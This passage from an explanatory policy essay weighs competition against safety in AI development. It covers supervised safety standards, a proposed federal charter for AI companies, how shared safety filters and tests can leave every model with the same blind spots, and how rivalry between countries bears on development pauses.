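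### Separate owners with supervised safety rules

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Blair Levin argue in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) that the country can have both. They want the antitrust agencies to keep investigating AI deals while telling companies that cooperation on safety is allowed and expected. Companies and civil society groups would write safety standards under the supervision of a government body, which would also check compliance and penalise violations. The market would reward companies that did better than the minimum.

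Wheeler and Levin take their examples from other industries. Power companies remain separate but belong to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes rules to prevent blackouts under a federal regulator's supervision. Wheeler and Levin also praise the National Society of Professional Engineers for its code of ethics, part of which the Supreme Court struck down in 1978. That example also shows a limit on such cooperation, since engineers may agree to work only in fields they understand but may not agree to avoid competing on price.

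For AI, the law could set the safety threshold and require any developer whose model failed it to stop, so developers would not need to make promises to one another. Outside evaluators could check compliance, and Holland & Knight notes that they can work inside each company without coordination between competitors. Amodei has moved in this direction. His November essay proposes legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

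Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes further in combining the two aims, as she wants both to limit the power of large technology companies and to prevent harm. AI companies would need a public charter to operate and federal approval for high-risk systems. They could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not hold shares in one another, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is still a framework, not a bill, and doesn't define "AI company".

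Supervision can also harm competition. A company that helps write a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected in September that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. If compliance is expensive, small developers may stop training their own base models, which would reduce the diversity that competition law was supposed to protect.

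### When safety methods make models alike

Felstead expects developers that cooperate on safety to keep offering different products. But products that differ in price and features can still share a weakness. If every developer uses the same filter to block dangerous requests, a method that gets around the filter on one model works on all of them.

In the earlier example of two companies testing each other's models, only 9% of serious faults escaped both companies when their tests were independent. If the companies adopt one shared set of tests, the second company finds the same 70% of faults as the first, and 30% escape. Shared tests could still be worthwhile if they were much better than either company's own, but they would have to find 91% of faults to match the two separate sets.

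Some kinds of cooperation carry less of this risk. Developers who read another developer's incident report learn what went wrong but have to find their own solutions, whereas a shared training method gives every model the same solution and the same gaps. A regulator could therefore require developers to report incidents and meet a common minimum standard, but let them choose how to meet it. However, good methods would spread more slowly, and some developers would keep using worse ones.

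Sharing test results also tells each developer how close its rivals are, and in the racing model this knowledge often makes teams take more risks. A regulator or auditor could reduce this danger by collecting the results and passing on only what other developers need to fix a fault. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust developers need to reach an agreement.

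### Rivalry between countries

A country that keeps its developers separate may fall behind one that combines them. Suppose country A has three times as much computing power as country B, and B gives all of its computing power to one developer. If A did the same, its model's error would be about 5% lower than B's, according to the scaling law from the discussion of fast followers. If A split its computing power equally among four developers, each would have a quarter less than B's developer, and its model's error would be about 1% higher. That difference is small for a single question but could matter in long tasks.

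This calculation leaves out how competition affects effort. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that the United States was "blessed" to have at least five leading developers, whose models overtook one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If he is right, splitting up developers may help a country stay ahead. That would answer the objection about national rivalry but strengthen the one about racing, because companies would be moving fast partly out of fear of losing to each other.

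Rivalry between countries is a more serious problem for a pause. If American developers are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and stop for six months, they lose half their lead unless the Chinese developers stop too. Neither government has shown much interest in a pause. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

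A law could require pauses only while the domestic lead stayed above a set length, such as six months. Developers would then have a reason to use part of the lead for safety and would know when they could resume. But the regulator would need a reliable estimate of what foreign developers had built in secret. If it overestimated their progress, it would cancel pauses even though the lead was still long enough, and announcing that the lead had shrunk could make every developer hurry.
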